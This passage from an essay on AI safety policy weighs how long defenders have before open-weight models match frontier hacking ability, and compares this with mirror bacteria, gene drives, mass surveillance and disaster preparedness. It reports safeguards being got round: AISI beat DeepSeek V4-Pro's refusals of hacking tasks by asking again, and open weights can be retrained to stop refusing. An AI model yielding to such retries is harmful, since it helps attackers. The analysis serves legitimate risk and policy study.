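| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. But AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

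All these estimates also measure a buffer that has just ended, and the next one could be different. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match it between August and November.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in the company's own tests, the model matched the best closed models at finding known flaws. On a harder test of building attacks, it scored 54 percent, against 78 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 32 percent for Kimi K3, another open-weight model. In July, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of attack in 41 tasks set by American and British government institutes, while the best closed models averaged 20. The article suggests from this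 result that alarm about models like GLM-5.3 may exceed the threat, but GLM-5.3's higher score a month later makes the result less reassuring.

The way Z.ai made GLM-5.3 is more worrying for the buffer. According to the company's description of *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training, during which "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Because the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, someone else with enough money and skill could have produced a similar improvement without waiting for a new release. Toner says her strategy could fail if a new technique suddenly made models that are already widespread much better at hacking.

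### What defenders can build in time

Defenders can complete some work within a few months. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after getting early access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Defenders used the best model before attackers had anything as good, which is what Toner hopes for.

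A fix protects only the people who have installed it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect users who update late. But Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before the update containing it goes out. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding and fixing more bugs therefore gives attackers more hints, unless updates also reach users faster.

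In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is more optimistic. He asked a publicly available model to check his personal website, and it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them. But few people would suffer if a repair broke his website, whereas a hospital has to test changes before it makes them. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

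Larger defences take much longer than any of the estimated buffers. The US government's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair flaws automatically, took two years from its announcement in August 2023 to its final. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave organisations until 2035 to finish moving to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days, which was a record.

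For slow-moving organisations, early access to a model may matter more than a better model. A hypothetical water company has six months before a new hacking ability becomes widely available. It waits two months for access to a closed model that has the ability, spends a month scanning its systems, waits a month for a contractor, and needs three months to test and install the repairs without interrupting the supply. It finishes a month late. Scanning twice as fast would save only two weeks, but getting access on the first day would let it finish a month early.

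### After the weights are public

Once people run a model on their own computers, its developer can no longer monitor them, ban them, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that this loss of control is permanent, because people can copy the weights and pass them on. They can also retrain a model to stop refusing, though sometimes retraining is unnecessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

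Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay it could still have cancelled the release, but it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified the model afterwards. The delay was worthwhile, but two weeks adds only about 11 percent to a four-month buffer.

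The safety case for an open-weight release therefore has to rely on what the model cannot do or on what society can withstand. The adaptation argument needs the best evidence here, because the developer cannot help society respond and nobody can reverse the release. The decision is easier when an equally capable open-weight model already exists, because attackers gain little from another one. Most of the added danger comes from the first open-weight release at a given level of capability, which ends the buffer.

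Supporters of open release reply that it helps defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company after commercial models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Papadatos calls this overstated, and many potential victims lack the computing power to run such a model themselves.

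### Mirror life: no defence to build

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., *Science*, 2024) argues against doing so.

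Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss much of an infection by mirror bacteria. The viruses and many of the predators that normally keep bacteria in check would have similar trouble. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

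Adamala and colleagues find the possible responses to mirror bacteria inadequate. Doctors might treat some patients with suitable antibiotics, but nobody could treat the world's forests and wild animals. Early detection would not help much either, because no known method could remove the bacteria once they were growing in soil and water. Adamala and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in biological containment, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Containment can fail, and someone could deliberately leave it out.

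A mirror bacterium is thought to be at least a decade away, which is far more warning than any estimate of the AI buffer gives. But warning is valuable only if it leads to a defence that works, and nobody knows of one that would protect whole ecosystems from mirror bacteria. Defenders against AI-assisted hacking, by contrast, mostly know what to do but may not have time to do it.

A mirror bacterium could not digest many ordinary nutrients, so critics can dispute the danger by arguing that it might starve. But it could use some nutrients, such as glycerol, that have no left- or right-handed form, and a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could live on light, carbon dioxide and minerals. Other scientists worry more about what a ban would cover. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image proteins, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms remain a distant prospect and that fear of them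 should not stop research on mirror molecules, some of which could become longer-lasting drugs. Adamala and colleagues do not want to stop that research either. The current disagreement is about which research a ban should cover, for instance whether anyone should be allowed to build a mirror ribosome, the machinery that a cell uses to make proteins.

A lack of countermeasures cannot justify a ban by itself, since people accept many small dangers that they could not reverse. It is a strong argument for banning mirror bacteria because the worst outcome is so severe and society would lose little without them, as chemists can already make many useful mirror molecules without a living cell. Society would lose far more by giving up advanced AI, so banning it on the same grounds would require better evidence of danger.

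### Gene drives: a small trial may not stay small

Normally an animal passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to shrink populations of the mosquitoes that carry malaria, or to make them unable to transmit it. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so delaying the use of gene drives could also lead to deaths.

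Suppose a fraction q of the chromosomes in a population carry the drive. If it always copies itself, does not harm the mosquitoes and spreads through a single population that mates at random, the fraction after n generations is

1 − (1 − q)^(2^n)

While a gene drive is rare, its frequency roughly doubles every generation. A drive that starts on one chromosome in 1,000 reaches 64 percent after 10 generations and 98 percent after 12, which is a year for a species with one generation a month. Real drives spread more slowly, partly because they harm the animals and some animals evolve resistance, but the time available to respond is still short by the standards of environmental regulators.

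Supporters of gene drives cite reversibility as a reason to proceed. In *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (2014), Esvelt and colleagues proposed that researchers could undo a harmful drive by releasing another that overwrites it. But the second drive would leave its own genetic material behind, and it could not bring back an insect population that had already collapsed. It would also have to catch up with the first. Vella and colleagues (2017) modelled several countermeasures of this kind and found that the original drive could persist alongside them. The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) advised against relying on one drive as the only way to correct another.

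The National Academies also recommended testing in stages, from the laboratory through confined field trials to a limited release. Staging works well for an ordinary genetically modified mosquito, which dies out if researchers stop releasing it, but less well for a drive that spreads by itself. Noble and colleagues (2018) calculated that even a few escaped animals carrying a fairly inefficient drive would probably spread it through most populations they could reach, so the first small field trial could become the full release.

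Esvelt later regretted having suggested self-spreading drives for conservation, and he and his colleagues have designed drives that eventually stop spreading. In their "daisy-chain" design, each element helps the next one spread, but nothing helps the first. The first element gradually disappears, then the second spreads more slowly, and so on down the chain. If this works outdoors, researchers could hold a trial that ends by itself, and staging would again be a good reason to proceed.

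A project in Burkina Faso shows the value of starting with releases that can still be stopped. Target Malaria, a research consortium, began its releases there in 2019 with sterile male mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. In August 2025, soon after another release without a drive, the government ordered the project to stop. It could expect the released insects to die out because they carried no gene drive. The order was not evidence that the mosquitoes were harmful. Similarly, an AI developer can widen access to a model in stages and withdraw it, but only until it publishes the weights.

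### The case for much stronger detection

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction and nobody had a defence. He imagines that people could make a nuclear explosive at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be about 8,000 attackers worldwide. Emergency services could not make up for the destruction of that many cities.

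Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, states cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He does not claim to prove the hypothesis, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

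If an attack causes harm within minutes, someone has to detect it while it is being prepared. Bostrom describes an extreme version of this detection, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when someone seems to be preparing an attack. He uses it to explore what stabilising a world exposed to such attacks could require, and he acknowledges that a government could use it for oppression.

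That danger is the strongest objection. A system that can find a secret weapons workshop can also find a secret opposition meeting, and whoever controls it may become harder to remove than any earlier ruler. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a worldwide totalitarian government could last a very long time because it would have no foreign rivals to compete with it or inspire its subjects. Constant surveillance would also immediately take away everyone's privacy to prevent an attack that might never come.

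Worldwide surveillance would be hard to run even with honest officials. If the system wrongly flagged each person only once in 1,000 years, 8 billion people would still produce about 22,000 false alarms a day, and officers would have to respond to each within minutes. Much narrower controls have been difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has needed an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable at all because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is scarce and physical.

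Bostrom's supporters can reply that a few months of preparation are useless against a weapon that has no defence. Toner accepts that her strategy might not prevent a catastrophe, especially if several new threats arrive together. She suggests screening access to key services and materials, such as made-to-order DNA. This is milder than watching everyone because it covers thousands of orders instead of billions of people, and it could catch someone before they had a weapon. The case for a panopticon is weak as long as the most dangerous projects still need services or materials that governments can screen.

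### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Anyone who argues that society can cope needs a way to measure whether it can. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit tried to measure this for outbreaks with the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to them. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, Britain came second, and New Zealand came 35th.

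COVID-19 began within three months. More than a million Americans died of it, and Britain also had a high death rate, while New Zealand kept the virus out for most of two years. Haider and colleagues (2020) compared countries early in the pandemic and found that neither the index nor the Joint External Evaluation correlated with how quickly countries detected and responded to the disease or how many people died.

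However, simple comparisons of scores with recorded deaths are biased against the index. High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, who were more likely to die of COVID-19, and better laboratories, which recorded more of the deaths. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths, which include those that nobody attributed to COVID-19, and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Several of these researchers had worked on the index and so had an interest in the result, but their adjustments are reasonable.

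Bollyky and colleagues (2022) also adjusted for age and other differences across 177 countries, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government and each other more had fewer infections, perhaps because more people followed advice. This correlation does not prove that raising trust would have prevented infections.

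The index never promised a good American response. It warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared, and it ranked the United States near the bottom for access to health care. Still, a reader who looked at the total score would have expected the United States to do better than almost any other country. Such a score mostly counts laboratories, plans and laws. It can show that a country lacks something it needs, but a safety case that cites a high score would also need evidence that leaders will use what they have and that the public will cooperate.

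### Taking credit for someone else's capacity

Another problem with a developer using the adaptation argument is that hospitals, software companies and government agencies do most of the adapting, and the developer may neither own nor fund them.

A response plan can overstate how much responders will be able to do. BP's plan for a spill in the Gulf of Mexico claimed access to equipment that could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. Much of it belonged to contractors that other oil companies' plans also relied on. In April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. It leaked for 87 days, at no more than about 62,000 barrels a day, and government scientists estimated that skimming ships recovered about 3 percent of the oil. The claimed capacity was about eight times the leak's peak rate, but it assumed that the equipment was in the right place and conditions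 were good.

American regulators then required companies to show, before drilling new deepwater wells, that they could get equipment to contain a blowout. Four large oil companies set up a joint organisation to provide it. They did not each own a full set, but they paid for the equipment and had a definite right to use it. A developer could do something similar. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio pays for part of the detection system that a safety case about biological misuse might cite, though not for the hospitals and health officials who would have to act on a warning.

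Most arrangements in AI are looser. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses, security companies to help operators of vital services, governments to fund those that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide access, funding and training. This division of work is sensible, but the letter sets no amounts or deadlines. It also describes hospitals and water utilities as being at risk now, so it is better evidence that the capacity is missing than that a developer can count on it.

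The organisations expected to respond to an accident may also refuse to take part. In 1983, Suffolk County on Long Island decided that it could not safely evacuate people around the new Shoreham nuclear plant, and declined to join in emergency planning. The federal regulator later changed its rules so that it could assume local officials would do their best in a real accident, and in April 1989 it licensed the plant to run at full power. By then the plant's owner had agreed with the state to close it, and it never operated commercially. The regulator's assumption was plausible, since officials were unlikely to ignore an accident, but officials who have never practised a plan will carry it out more slowly. The people who would bear the risk had also objected to the plant.

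Existing capacity can also decay, as CISA's has, and several developers may count the same capacity in their safety cases. Suppose ten developers rely on an agency that can handle two serious incidents at once, and each needs its help in one week out of ten. If the incidents are independent, three or more developers will need the agency in about 7 percent of weeks. If one new jailbreak works on all their models, they may all need help in the same week. Each safety case could look sound by itself, so somebody has to compare the developers' combined needs with what the agency can handle.

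The United States has a good rule that ties airline flights to an airport's ability to fight fires. A fire engine must be able to reach the middle of the farthest runway used by airliners within three minutes of an alarm. If an engine breaks down and the airport cannot restore the required capacity within 48 hours, it normally has to limit flights to those that the remaining equipment can protect. Airlines can therefore rely on fire crews they do not employ, but they may lose some flights when those crews lose an engine.

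The developer of a closed model could accept the same condition. It would name the outside capacity it relies on, get its owner's agreement, test it regularly, and restrict the model when the capacity falls below an agreed level. The developer of an open-weight model could do all of this except restrict the model, because people would keep using it after the capacity had fallen.
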